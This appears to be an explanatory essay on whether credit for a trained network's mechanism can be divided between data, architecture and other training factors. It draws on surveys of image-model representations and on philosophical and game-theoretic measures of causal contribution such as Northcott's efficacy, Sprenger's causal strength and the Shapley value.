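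A survey of existing models can't remove the pairing between data and architecture. In a hypothetical field where the both-needed table is true, 100 published networks might include 45 with D1 and A1, 45 with D0 and A0, and five with each mismatched pair. The data alone would account for 82% of the variance in outcomes, and so would the architecture alone. These shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap. If an analyst fits the data first and the architecture second, the data get 82%, the architecture 9% and the interaction 9%. Fitting the architecture first swaps the shares of the two main effects, much as Huang and Mackay found when they changed the order in which they fitted genetic effects.

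Without the ten mismatched networks, the survey data cannot distinguish even the both-needed table from the either-suffices table. In both tables, every D1–A1 network has the mechanism and every D0–A0 network lacks it. The same would be true if the architecture made no difference.

### Which factor shapes what image models represent?

Several groups have surveyed image models to learn which factor makes their representations (the list of numbers a layer produces for an image) similar to those of people or other networks. The groups reached different conclusions, and much of the disagreement comes from which models they included.

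*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared networks' choices with 1.46 million human judgements about which of three images was the odd one out. A network's choice was the image outside the pair with the most similar representations. Guessing would match the human choice a third of the time, and because people disagree, no method could match it more than about 67% of the time. The researchers concluded that a model's architecture and size have essentially no effect on this match, while its data and objective matter much more.

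They also looked at controlled subsets, because pretrained models differ in many ways at once. ResNet-50 networks trained with different objectives varied substantially in how well they matched human choices. Networks with different architectures, all trained with ordinary cross-entropy, matched human choices about equally well, even though their ImageNet accuracies varied a great deal. This is much better evidence than the raw survey, but it covers only one row and one column of the table. In the both-needed table, someone who compared A0 with A1 only under D0 would also conclude that architecture has no effect. Ruling out something similar here would require varying the architecture under other objectives too.

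The evidence about data is weaker. Models such as CLIP, which learn to match images with their captions, agreed with people better than ImageNet models did, but they differ from ImageNet models in both data and objective. A very large vision transformer helps to separate these factors, because it was trained as an ordinary classifier on about 3 billion images. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear transformation of each model's representations to human choices and tested it on new images. This classifier and the image-text models then all scored between 60% and 61.5%. That suggests a large and varied dataset can produce the improvement without captions, although the evidence comes from only one network. The transformation also shrank the differences among objectives, so how much credit the objective gets depends partly on how one measures agreement with people.

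In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) credited the objective and found little effect of architecture or data. They compared 64 pretrained models on 23 sets of images and assessed consistency across the sets rather than agreement with humans. For every pair of models, they measured how similar the representations were on one set, then checked whether the pairs that were most alike there were also most alike on another. The correlation between sets averaged 0.76. It was highest among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and lowest when image-text models were paired with supervised classifiers.

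In this sample it is hard to separate the objective from the data. All nine models trained on ImageNet-21k, the 14-million-image version, were supervised, and none of the fourteen image-text models was trained on either version of ImageNet. The image-text models were all in the two classes with the largest datasets, which included only four other models. Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap may confound the analysis. They point out that models trained on the smaller ImageNet have varied objectives and don't show the low consistency of some other groups. That supports a role for the objective, but nobody can estimate from these models what effect the image-text objective would have with ImageNet data.

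They also excluded models trained on specialized or synthetic images. This left only broad collections of photographs, so the choice of data was unlikely to make much difference, and the researchers report that training on less diverse images noticeably affects consistency. Other work has found strong effects of data when the training sets vary more widely. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* held the architecture fixed, for example at ResNet-50, and found that networks trained on broad image collections predicted brain responses better than those trained on a narrow domain such as faces.

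Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) objected in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* that earlier studies, including a survey by Colin Conwell and colleagues, had used pretrained networks that differed in objective, architecture and data at once. They instead trained eight versions of DINOv3, a self-supervised vision transformer, and tested how well a linear function of each network's activity predicted human brain activity in response to the same images.

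Model size, amount of training and type of image all mattered. The average correlation with brain scans rose from 0.096 for a model with 21 million weights to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion. Training roughly tripled the score of the largest model, which has 7 billion weights. With size and number of images held fixed, a network trained on ordinary photographs scored higher than one trained on satellite pictures or on microscope images of cells. No effect was attributed to the objective because it was the same for every model.

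These models can only partly test the claim that the three factors also interact. The researchers followed each network through training, so they could see whether size or image type changed the course of learning. But all the networks trained on satellite or cell images had 300 million weights, so the experiment can't show whether size matters more with photographs than with other images. The researchers also trained each configuration only once, and their significance tests covered variation among the people scanned, not among random seeds.

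Raugel and colleagues found an effect of model size where Muttenthaler and colleagues found none, and the choice of models may not be the main reason for the difference. The effect on brain scores was small, about 11% across a fiftyfold range of sizes, and clearest in higher-level regions of the cortex. Muttenthaler and colleagues used people's judgments of which of three pictures is the odd one out, and that measure may not detect such an effect.

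All of these comparisons concern differences among networks, but the networks may share much of their resemblance to the brain. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, compared networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. The dimensions of representation that the networks shared matched human brain scans best. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. In Raugel and colleagues' experiment, too, even training on images of cells made the networks more brain-like. Whatever produces the shared resemblance contributes little to the variance among networks in any of these samples.

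## Can the credit for one model's mechanism be divided?

Surveys of image models explain differences among many networks. Someone who has found a mechanism in one network usually wants to know what produced it there, and variance shares don't answer that. Lewontin held that nobody can assign quantities to the interacting causes of a single event, and Egeland (2023), in *Heritability and Etiology*, agrees, although he defends a causal reading of heritability. But physicists do divide the credit for a single event, for example when gravity and electricity act on one particle. The philosopher Elliott Sober began with this example in *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober 2010, first published in 1988) and compared it with the case of interacting causes.

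### Contribution and difference

Suppose gravity and an electrical force pull a particle in the same direction, and it accelerates at 10 metres per second squared. Gravity alone would accelerate it at 6, and the electrical force alone at 4. Newton's law of gravity gives the gravitational force from the masses, and Coulomb's law gives the electrical force from the charges.

Sober distinguished the question of how much gravity contributed from the question of how much difference it made. For the particle, both have the same answer. Gravity supplied 6 of the 10 units of acceleration, and without it the acceleration would drop by 6.

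Neither answer depends on what other particles are like. In this sense the answers are local: they depend only on the individual and the causes that act on it. (Lewontin's objection that heritability is local, which Bourrat (2019), in *Heritability, causal influence and locality*, discusses, is about populations instead.)

Jane is 160 cm tall. We can't say how much of her height came from her genes and how much from her environment, because neither would have produced any height without the other. We can still ask what difference her genes made, but the answer depends on which other genes we compare them with. In this invented table, Jane has genotype G2 and grew up in environment E2.

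| Height (cm) | E1 | E2 | E3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 150 | 160 | 160 |
| G2 | 150 | 160 | 160 |
| G3 | 160 | 170 | 170 |

If the people around Jane all have G1 or G2 and grew up in E1 or E2, genes make no difference to anyone's height, and an analysis of variance would attribute all the variation to the environment. If they have G2 or G3 and grew up in E2 or E3, the environment makes no difference, and the analysis would attribute all the variation to genes. Jane's own development is the same in both cases. Sober accepted the odd-sounding consequence that genes can be a cause of height even when the calculated size of their effect is zero.

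The table is additive, because replacing G2 with G3 adds 10 cm in every environment. Lewontin made an exception for additive effects, and with them we can say what a particular change of genotype would do to Jane's height wherever she grew up. But we still can't say how many of her 160 cm came from her genes, so additivity is not enough for a local answer about contribution.

Sober imagined a kind of growth for which the credit could be divided. Suppose that genes and environment each supply "height particles", and that every particle adds a millimetre. If Jane received 900 particles from her genes and 700 from her environment, we could work out how much each contributed by examining her alone. Sober conjectured that we can ask how much each cause contributed only if the ways they produce the effect can be measured in a common unit. Forces meet this condition, but genes and environments do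 not.

The height particle example also shows that credit can be divided without additivity. Jane's diet might change the number of particles her genes supply, and change it more for some genotypes than for others. The table of heights would no longer be additive, but we could still count the particles in Jane.

A cannon has no such currency. If we ignore air resistance, a ball fired over level ground travels a distance

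R = v² sin(2θ) / g

where v is its speed as it leaves the barrel, θ is the angle of the barrel and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the ball lands 800 metres away, we can't say how many of those metres came from the gunpowder and how many from the angle. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum:

log R = 2 log v + log sin(2θ) − log g

An analysis of variance on the logarithms of the distances would show no interaction between speed and angle. But taking logarithms only changes the scale on which we record distance, and we still can't divide the 800 metres between the two.

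### Efficacy relative to a baseline

Sober concluded that different sciences understand the apportioning of causal responsibility differently. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, disagreed and proposed one formula for physics and biology alike. The efficacy of a cause C is

E(C & W) − E(C₀ & W₀)

Here E is the size of the effect, C is the actual level of the cause, and C₀ is the baseline level we compare it with. W and W₀ are the background conditions under C and C₀. They should be the same, as in a controlled experiment, except for whatever the switch from C to C₀ changes.

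Northcott illustrated the formula with an invented table of corn heights in centimetres, for three strains of plant and three fertilizers.

| | SuperGro | FastGro | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | 145 | 115 | 85 |
| Normal | 140 | 110 | 80 |
| Cheap | 135 | 105 | 75 |

The strains average 115, 110 and 105 cm, the fertilizers average 140, 110 and 80 cm, and the overall average is 110 cm. The sum of squares for each factor is the total of its averages' squared distances from 110, multiplied by three because each average covers three cells. This gives 3(5² + 0² + 5²) = 150 for genes and 3(30² + 0² + 30²) = 5,400 for environment. In this population, fertilizer therefore matters far more than strain.

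Suppose a single Expensive plant grown with SuperGro reached 145 cm. Northcott's suggested baseline for its whole environment is interstellar space, where it would not grow at all. The environment's efficacy is then 145 − 0 = 145 cm. The baseline for the genes is no genes, or a genotype from which no plant would develop, so their efficacy is also 145 cm.

These two figures add up to twice the height of the plant because each one measures the height we would lose by removing one cause while keeping the other. Northcott's formula, unlike some numerical measures, doesn't require the shares to sum to one. Removing both causes would also lose 145 cm, so the formula never credits either cause, or both together, with more than the whole plant. The same is true of the both-needed table, where removing either D1 or A1 loses the entire mechanism.

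Other baselines give different figures for the same plant. Compared with the average of the two other fertilizers, SuperGro made a difference of 145 − ½(115 + 85) = 45 cm. Compared with the average of the two other strains, the Expensive genes made a difference of 145 − ½(140 + 135) = 7.5 cm. Northcott used these results to reconcile two seemingly conflicting claims: genes and environment are equally indispensable when the baseline is their absence, but the environment mattered more when the baseline is the other products on sale.

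All four figures are differences, however, and none is a contribution in Sober's sense. Northcott (2005) replied in *Comparing apples with oranges* that we don't need a common unit to compare causes. In his example, a man calls his small dog just as a huge gust of wind blows it towards him. No unit measures both calls and gusts, but we can compare how far the dog moved because of each. Northcott thought the comparison depends on whether the causes are separable, meaning that at least one of them can produce some of the effect by itself. He thought that height particles would help only if they made the effects of genes and environment separable.

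He also described two lightning bolts, one stronger than the other, that together trigger a reaction in a pool of chemicals that neither has enough energy to trigger alone. We can measure both bolts' energy in the same unit, but Northcott argued that neither deserves more credit for the reaction. This example is less damaging to Sober than the dog example, because it is still reasonable to say that the stronger bolt contributed more energy. But that doesn't give it a larger share of the reaction, which either happens or doesn't.

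### Why the analysis of variance handles baselines badly

Northcott mainly objects that the analysis of variance gives the same answer whatever alternatives are available. Suppose a farmer grows equal numbers of all nine kinds of corn plant and can make one change. If the choice is between using the Expensive strain for two-thirds of the plants and using SuperGro on half of them (splitting the rest equally in each case), changing the strains would raise the average height by 2.5 cm and changing the fertilizers would raise it by 7.5 cm. If the choice is instead between using the Expensive strain for every plant and raising SuperGro's share to 40%, changing the strains would add 5 cm and changing the fertilizers only 3 cm. In both cases, the sum of squares is larger for fertilizer than for strain.

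Another invented example applies the method to a single decision. A farmer has an old greenhouse and an old strain, and can afford to replace only one.

| Yield per plant | Old greenhouse | New greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Old strain | 4 | 6 |
| New strain | 8 | 2 |

The new strain would raise the yield by 4 and the new greenhouse by 2, so the farmer should buy the strain. But both strains average 5 across the two greenhouses, so the sum of squares is zero for strains, while it is 4 for greenhouses. Going by main effects, the greenhouse looks like the better purchase, because the averages include the yield of 2 from buying both, which the farmer can't afford.

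A careful user of the method would also report the interaction, whose sum of squares is 16 out of a total of 20. The farmer would then know not to trust the main effects, but would have to go back to the individual yields to decide which purchase to make. Northcott acknowledged that biologists use common sense in such cases, but replied that if they have to depart from the method to avoid bad advice, it can't be a satisfactory definition of causal efficacy.

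### Holmes and Watson

Northcott's formula also gives two answers to a puzzle he took from Sober. Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty, but if he hadn't, Watson would have. Holmes's shot clearly killed Moriarty, yet it seems to have made no difference, because Moriarty would have died anyway.

Let E be 1 if Moriarty dies and 0 if he survives. If the baseline is that neither man fires, the efficacy of Holmes's shot is 1 − 0 = 1. If the baseline is that Watson fires instead, it is 1 − 1 = 0. Northcott argued that the two intuitions conflict only because people don't say which baseline they have in mind.

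The first baseline needs some defence because it holds Watson's inaction fixed. Watson was ready to shoot, so the natural assumption is that he would have fired if Holmes had not. Northcott conceded that his reading of the counterfactual is non-standard, and that David Lewis's well-known theory of counterfactuals would normally give Holmes's shot a value of zero. The formula can therefore express the judgement that the shot was important only if we first choose a baseline that gives that result.

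### Do data and architecture have a common currency?

In a trained network, the natural place to look for Sober's common currency is the weights. Plain SGD with a constant learning rate produces the final weights by adding up all the steps:

w_T = w₀ − η Σ ∇L(wₜ, dₜ)

Each of the T batches in the sum adds its own step, so one could measure how far each batch moved the weights, much as one could count the bricks each bricklayer laid. This works even though the size of a step depends on earlier batches, because a common currency doesn't require additivity in Lewontin's sense. But this measure compares pieces of data only with one another, since the architecture affects every step through L rather than adding steps of its own.

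If the both-needed table is true, following the mechanism during training does not separate the data's contribution from the architecture's. Suppose a score for how strongly the network shows the mechanism rises from 0.02 before the first step to 0.95 after the last, so that the changes at each step add up to 0.93. The same data would have left a network with architecture A0 without the mechanism, so the 0.93 depends on the architecture as much as on the data. It would therefore be a mistake to credit the 0.93 to the data and only the initial 0.02 to the architecture.

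In the either-suffices table, the history of training can sometimes show which factor produced the mechanism. The network with architecture A1 treats every position in the photograph alike before it has seen any data. Once it learns to recognize an object in one place, it can recognize it elsewhere (at least in this idealized example), so it learns nothing more about position from photographs with shifted objects. The architecture is like Holmes, and the data are like Watson, who would have fired if Holmes hadn't. This identifies the cause for this network, but it doesn't divide the credit. In other cases both factors might act on the weights together, as if both men had fired at once, and the training record might then give no reason to prefer either.

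### What would no architecture mean?

Northcott's formula needs a baseline, though not a common unit for the factors. For three of the factors, absence has a clear meaning under plain SGD. With no data, training never takes a step. With an objective that gives every answer the same loss, the gradient is zero. With a learning rate of zero, the optimizer never changes the weights. Each case leaves the same untrained network, which scores 0.02. Data, objective and optimizer therefore each have an efficacy of 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93, whatever the mechanism is and however the network learned it.

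Removing the architecture leaves no network, not even an untrained one, so there is nothing to score. We could set the score to zero, as Northcott did for the height of a plant without genes, and the efficacy of the architecture would then be 0.95. But the extra 0.02 over data would come from that convention, so it would be no reason to rank architecture higher.

Bourrat reached a similar result for genes and environment. If "absent" counts as a possible value for each, both are potential difference makers for any trait, because removing either one leaves no trait.

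Northcott (2008), in *Weighted Explanations in History*, observed that it often makes little sense to speak of a cause as absent, and gave temperature and genotype as examples. In such cases he recommended using a specific alternative as the baseline, which seems right for architectures too. A fully connected network, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, has no special structure for images or text, but it still has an inductive bias, so it is another architecture rather than a neutral baseline.

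The effect of an architecture can change sign depending on which alternative it is compared with. Among the networks pre-trained on Google's 303 million photographs, the best vision transformer of 2020 was more accurate than the large ResNet but less accurate than NFNet-F4+. The networks also differed in optimizer and size, but the effect of using a transformer clearly has no single value here.

### Who chooses the alternatives?

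Northcott accepted that the choice of baseline depends on what people want to know, but denied that this makes efficacy arbitrary. He compared efficacy to relative velocity, which is objective once we say what it is relative to.

Suppose a team trains a network that scores 0.95 for some mechanism. With everything else unchanged, the two other datasets it considered would have given scores of 0.85 and 0.15, and the two other architectures 0.65 and 0.55. Compared with the average alternative, the data have an efficacy of 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 and the architecture 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. If the team then learns that it could never have licensed the 0.15 dataset, it may drop that dataset from the comparison. The efficacy of the data then falls to 0.10, well below that of the architecture, although the trained network has not changed.

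Each ranking is correct for the alternatives it is based on. Someone who wants to prevent the mechanism in the next model should compare the actual settings with those the team could feasibly use instead, while someone who wants to know how much an earlier decision mattered should compare them with the options available at the time.

The researcher also has to choose how to handle the random seed. Changing only the text in the training set lets the researcher keep the same initial weights. Changing the architecture usually changes the number or arrangement of the weights, so the original initial weights may have no counterpart, even with the same seed. It is therefore sensible to train the alternative architecture from many seeds and use the fraction of networks that develop the mechanism. Northcott allowed for this by letting E stand for a probability when the effect either happens or doesn't.

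Suppose the actual configuration produces the mechanism in only 60% of runs and the alternative never does. The architecture then has an efficacy of 0.6 if we average over seeds for both configurations, and 1 if we take as given that this network has the mechanism. The first figure measures how reliably the configuration produces the mechanism, and the second is the probability that this network would have lacked it under the alternative.

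## What do numerical measures of causal contribution say when causes interact?

Northcott's efficacy is one of several measures of causation. In *Consilience in Causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2025) examined more than a dozen such measures from several fields and found that they are built from necessity and sufficiency. The two tables are a good test of any such measure because, for the network with data D1 and architecture A1, D1 was necessary but not sufficient for the mechanism in the both-needed table, and sufficient but not necessary in the either-suffices table.

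### How much difference did the cause make?

Sprenger (2017), in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, defines the strength of a cause C for an effect E as

p\*(E | C) − p\*(E | ¬C)

Here p\*(E | C) is the probability of the effect if someone intervenes to bring C about, and p\*(E | ¬C) is its probability if someone brings about the alternative. The intervention matters because causes often occur together, as particular datasets and architectures do in published models.

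With the background held fixed, this is Northcott's formula applied to probabilities. Sprenger mainly adds an argument for using a difference. Suppose D1 affects the mechanism only by making the network more likely to form some simpler component first. If D1 raises the probability of the component by 0.8, and the component raises the probability of the mechanism by 0.5, the strength of D1 for the mechanism is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Sprenger proved that any measure that compares C with ¬C and multiplies along such chains ranks causes in the same order as the difference.

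The ratio of the two probabilities is a less sensible measure than their difference. Suppose that rain in New York raises the probability of high umbrella sales there from 0.3 to 0.6, and that FC Barcelona has an even chance of winning its next match. Rain then raises the probability of both high sales and a Barcelona win from 0.15 to 0.3. The ratio is 2 in both cases, as if rain influenced the combination as much as the sales alone, whereas the difference falls from 0.3 to 0.15.

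To use the formula, we need a causal model (a list of variables, with the probabilities and the direction of each influence) and a context. In the both-needed table, the strength of the data is 1 with one architecture and 0 with the other. If half the networks have each architecture, it equals the main effect. Sprenger accepts that context can make an apparently powerful cause weak. For example, if an assassin poisons a king's wine, and a reliable second assassin would have shot the king if he hadn't drunk it, the poison's strength is close to zero. The same is true of Holmes's shot when the baseline is that Watson fires.

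Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure that doesn't drop to zero when there is a backup. Let k be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the effect depended on the cause. The degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each vote for the winner is decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and the degree is 1/6. Calculating the degree requires knowing fully how the outcome depends on the causes, which for a trained network means the whole table of outcomes.

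The measure can miss differences between causes because it uses only the smallest set of changes. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example with three players, in which players 1 and 3 together count as responsible, and so do players 2 and 3. All three players get a degree of ½, although player 3 belongs to both pairs.

When people don't know how the outcome depends on the causes, they can average the degree of responsibility over the possibilities. Chockler and Halpern call this average the degree of blame. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) illustrates it with a firing squad of ten in which only one marksman's shot kills. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if nobody knows whose shot it was, each has a blame of 1/10.

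### How close did the cause come to being enough?

Three walkers find a jogger trapped under a tree trunk. Lifting the trunk takes two people, but all three lift it. No single walker's effort was sufficient or necessary, yet it would be odd to say that nobody caused the rescue. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, avoid this result with a test from legal theory, which counts an event as a cause if it is a necessary element of some sufficient set of events that actually occurred. Any two walkers' efforts form a sufficient set in which both are necessary, so all three efforts are causes.

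Braham and van Hees turn the test into a measure by counting. Let nᵢ be the number of sufficient sets that would no longer be sufficient without cause i. The share of cause i is

nᵢ / Σⱼ nⱼ

where the sum runs over all the causes. In one of their examples, a committee passes a proposal if member 1 votes for it or if at least three of the other four members do, and all five vote for it. Member 1 is essential to 11 sufficient sets: one in which member 1 votes alone, four with one other member and six with two others. Each of the other members is essential to three sets, so member 1 gets 11/23 and the others get 3/23 each.

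Legal theorists usually count only minimal sets, in which every member is essential. Member 1 would then get 1/13 and the others 3/13 each, although member 1 could do alone what takes three of the others. Braham and van Hees reject the restriction to minimal sets for this reason. Their measure assumes that no action works against the effect, so it can't handle Northcott's greenhouse example, in which the new strain and the new greenhouse each raise the yield but do badly together.

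If an effect has two causes and needs both, counting sets always gives them equal shares. Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, wanted to allow for unequal ones. He says that causation itself is all-or-nothing, but that several events can contribute to different degrees to a single causing of an effect. For instance, Alice and Bob can join hands around a tree and surround it together. It makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded the tree more than Bob did, but if she has longer arms, she contributed more to the surrounding. Suppose that causes C₁ to Cₙ together guaranteed the effect and that no smaller group of them would have. The degree of contribution of Cᵢ is then

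P(E | Cᵢ) / Σⱼ P(E | Cⱼ)

A cause therefore gets a larger share if the effect was more likely given that cause alone. Like Sprenger, Kaiserman ultimately uses probabilities under an intervention.

In Kaiserman's example, a committee has a chair with two votes and three ordinary members with one vote each. All four vote not to replace some old equipment, which later injures an employee. Three votes make a majority, so the chair and any one member would have been enough, as would the three ordinary members without the chair. If each person had an even chance of voting this way, the probability of the injury is 0.875 given the chair's vote and 0.625 given an ordinary member's. In a causing by the chair and one member, the chair contributed 0.875/(0.875 + 0.625), or 58%, and the member 42%. In the causing by the three ordinary members, each contributed a third. Kaiserman keeps these figures separate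 instead of combining them into one score for each person.

### The same network under four measures

The next table gives the data's measured causal contribution for the network with D1 and A1. The architecture's contribution equals the data's in every row, by symmetry.

| Measure | Both-needed | Either-suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Sprenger, with the other factor at its actual setting | 1 | 0 |
| Chockler and Halpern | 1 | ½ |
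| Braham and van Hees | ½ | ½ |
| Kaiserman, with D1 and A1 equally likely | ½ | 1 |

When either D1 or A1 would suffice, Chockler and Halpern's measure gives D1 a score of ½ because one change, from A1 to A0, would make the mechanism depend on the data. Kaiserman's measure gives D1 a score of 1 because D1 and A1 each caused the mechanism separately, and D1 contributed everything to one of these two causings.

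The measures differ even on which case gives the data more credit. Sprenger's formula and Chockler and Halpern's give the data more credit when both causes are needed, Kaiserman's gives it more when either suffices, and Braham and van Hees's gives it the same credit in both cases.

Kaiserman's figure of ½ also depends on how likely the alternatives were. If the team had a 90% chance of choosing A1 and a 50% chance of choosing D1, the data's share in the both-needed case would be 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. If we treat A1 as a fixed background condition, D1 becomes the only cause and gets 100%. The measure therefore fails Sober's test that a local answer depends only on the individual and the causes acting on it. It may also be hard to say how likely a team was to choose another architecture.

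### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953 as a way to share the proceeds of cooperation among the players in a game. To apply it to training, we treat each factor as a player and start with every factor at its baseline setting. We then switch the factors to their actual settings one at a time and record how much each switch changes the outcome. The result usually depends on the order, so we average over all possible orders. Let v(S) be the outcome when the factors in the set S have their actual settings and the rest have their baselines. The Shapley value of factor i among n factors is

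φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that excludes i. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. An exact calculation requires the outcome for every combination of actual and baseline settings.

With D0 and A0 as baselines, there are only two orders to average:

| Order of switching | Both-needed: data, architecture | Either-suffices: data, architecture |
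|---|---|---|
| Data first | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Architecture first | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Average | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

If two factors are switched one at a time, the second gets all the credit when both are needed, and the first gets it all when either is enough. Averaging over the two orders gives each factor half in both cases. Readers therefore can't tell from a report that data and architecture each contributed half whether the two need each other or can replace each other.

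An interaction index recovers the information that the averaging removed. For two factors, this index, I, is the interaction between them, which is +1 in the both-needed table and −1 in the either-suffices table. With more factors, the Shapley interaction index averages the same quantity over the settings of the other factors, with weights like those in the Shapley value.

The data's Shapley value equals the effect of switching the data alone, plus half of the index, I. That is 0 + ½ in the both-needed table and 1 − ½ in the either-suffices table. Recovering the original table requires both Shapley values, the index and the baseline outcome, which are four numbers, as many as the table itself contains.

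### What the axioms require

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies the following four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole difference between the actual outcome and the baseline outcome.
- Symmetry: two players whose effects are the same in every combination get equal shares.
- Null player: a player who never changes the outcome gets nothing.
- Additivity: if we add two games together, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of that player's shares in the separate games.

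Efficiency and symmetry determine the shares in our two tables. Data and architecture enter each table in the same way, so symmetry gives them equal shares. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to 1, so each gets half the credit. Because the axiom requires this sum, it is not a finding about training. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1, and in the both-needed table they add up to 2.

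Braham and van Hees considered basing their measure on the Shapley value but decided against it, mainly because of additivity. They argued that combining two games produces a completely different causal structure, and that we have no reason to expect the old values to determine the new ones. Our tables illustrate this. If a network can develop two mechanisms, one following the both-needed table and the other the either-suffices table, the number it develops is 0 with D0 and A0, 1 with either mixed configuration and 2 with D1 and A1. The two interactions cancel, so data and architecture each add one. The Shapley values also add up correctly, to 1 each, but the combined counts no longer show how each mechanism arose.

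### Changing the baseline or the players

Like Northcott's efficacy, the Shapley value depends on the baseline. Suppose that in the both-needed case a third architecture, A2, also develops the mechanism with D1 but not with D0. If A2 replaces A0 as the baseline, switching the data changes the outcome whether it is done first or second, and switching the architecture never does. The data's share rises from ½ to 1, although the network is the same.

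The shares also depend on what we count as one player. Suppose a mechanism appears only if the data, the learning rate and the weight decay are all right. If the learning rate and weight decay count as one player, the optimizer, then the data and the optimizer each get ½. Counting them separately lowers the data's share to ⅓ and gives the optimizer's two parts ⅔ together, because the mechanism appears only when the last of the three players switches, and each is last in a third of the orders.

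Splitting the optimizer into learning rate and weight decay can also reduce its share. If either the right data or the right optimizer is enough, the data make the difference in four of the six orders, all except the two in which they come last. The data therefore get ⅔, and the optimizer's two parts get ⅙ each.

| Optimizer's total share | As one player | As two players |
|---|---|---|
| Data and optimizer both needed | ½ | ⅔ |
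| Either is enough | ½ | ⅓ |

Braham and van Hees noticed the same problem in their own measure. Three firms each dump a different toxin into a river, and any one toxin would have killed the fish, so the measure gives each firm a ⅓ share. Firm 1 then buys firm 3's business and dumps both toxins. The river receives the same toxins as before, but there are now only two firms, so each gets ½. Braham and van Hees think firm 1 should get ⅔, so they calculate a share for each separate action and add up the shares for each firm.

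Braham and van Hees's solution assumes one correct way to divide what happened into actions. When firms dump different quantities of one toxin, they divide the toxin into equal portions, so litres serve as what Sober calls a common currency. A learning rate and a collection of text share no such unit. Data could count as one player, as several sources such as web pages and code, or as millions of documents.

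The game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a variant of the Shapley value that divides credit among fixed groups first and then within each group. It would keep the optimizer's share at ½ however many parts we split the optimizer into. But we would still have to choose the groups, and for plain SGD we can assign weight decay to the optimizer or to the objective without changing any update. In the both-needed example with three players, moving weight decay to the objective would cut the optimizer's share from ⅔ to ⅓.

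### Does causation come in degrees?

Some philosophers take the conflict between necessity and sufficiency as evidence that causation has no degrees. In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, Carolina Sartorio argues that if it did, closeness to necessity and closeness to sufficiency would be equally plausible measures of them. But the two measures sometimes conflict, and we have no principle for choosing between them. Her examples involve two assassins who shoot a victim at the same moment. In the first case either bullet alone would have killed the victim, and in the second both were needed. These cases have the same structure as our two tables. Each assassin contributed more in the second case if we judge by necessity, but more in the first if we judge by sufficiency. Sartorio concludes that the appearance of degrees is an illusion.

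Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* that we don't need degrees of causation. If one person deserves more blame for polluting a lake because their waste caused more of the pollution, we can cite the amount of pollution directly, and calling that person "more of a cause" adds nothing. Baron and colleagues then imagine that one of their co-authors had the guiding idea but did little work, another put in most of the hours on routine tasks, and a third wrote most of the words. Each fact matters for some purpose, such as deciding whom to thank or who should do the revisions, but none deserves to be called the degree of causation.

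They also argue that we can't merge these dimensions into one overall ranking. For this they borrow a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about combining voters' preferences. No method can turn every possible set of separate rankings into a complete overall ranking while meeting three further conditions:

1. If one cause ranks above another on every dimension, it ranks above it overall.
2. The overall order of two causes doesn't depend on how a third one ranks.
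3. No single dimension always decides the result.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because Arrow's theorem assumes that only the order on each dimension is available. Sprenger's measure uses magnitudes. As he points out, we can rewrite it as

p\*(E | C) + p\*(¬E | ¬C) − 1

The first term measures how close the cause is to being sufficient, and the second measures how close it is to being necessary. Their sum ranks all causes and meets all three conditions. Critics can still question the equal weighting, and nobody has a common scale for hours of work and good ideas.

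Baron and colleagues restrict their argument to single events. They find it plausible that one type of cause can be stronger than another, as when we say that smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity in the British population. Their argument would therefore apply to the claim that the data contributed 60% of the mechanism in one particular network, but not to estimates of how often a configuration produces a mechanism across seeds.

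*Causation comes in degrees* (Demirtas, 2022) defends the opposing view and points to how much people ordinarily rely on it. They ask which policy was more of a cause of the Covid-19 death toll, or which of two factories contributed more to a river's pollution. According to Baron and colleagues, one approach in Demirtas's work compares how much of a conserved quantity, such as energy, passes from each cause to the effect. That might work for lightning bolts, but data and architecture don't pass a conserved quantity to a network.

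In *Degrees of Token Causality*, a preprint accepted for a 2026 conference, Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg reply to Sartorio and to Baron and colleagues. Baron and colleagues had suggested that people who give graded answers in experiments may be reporting how sure they are that something was a cause. Illari and colleagues point out that the study cited for this found that the answers depend on both confidence and causal strength. Some participants were completely confident that something was a weak cause.

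People's judgements also depend systematically on how causes combine. If winning a prize requires both a six on a die and heads on a coin, people say that the six was more of a cause. If either event would be enough and both occur, they favour the more probable one. Sprenger's formula gives the same pattern if we leave the other event to chance. The six has a strength of ½ in both cases, while heads has ⅙ when both events are required and ⅚ when either is enough. This pattern suggests that the graded answers are probably not just an effect of the rating scale, but it doesn't support dividing an outcome into shares. *Plural Causes* reports that people's judgements about two causes together can't be derived from their judgements about each one separately.

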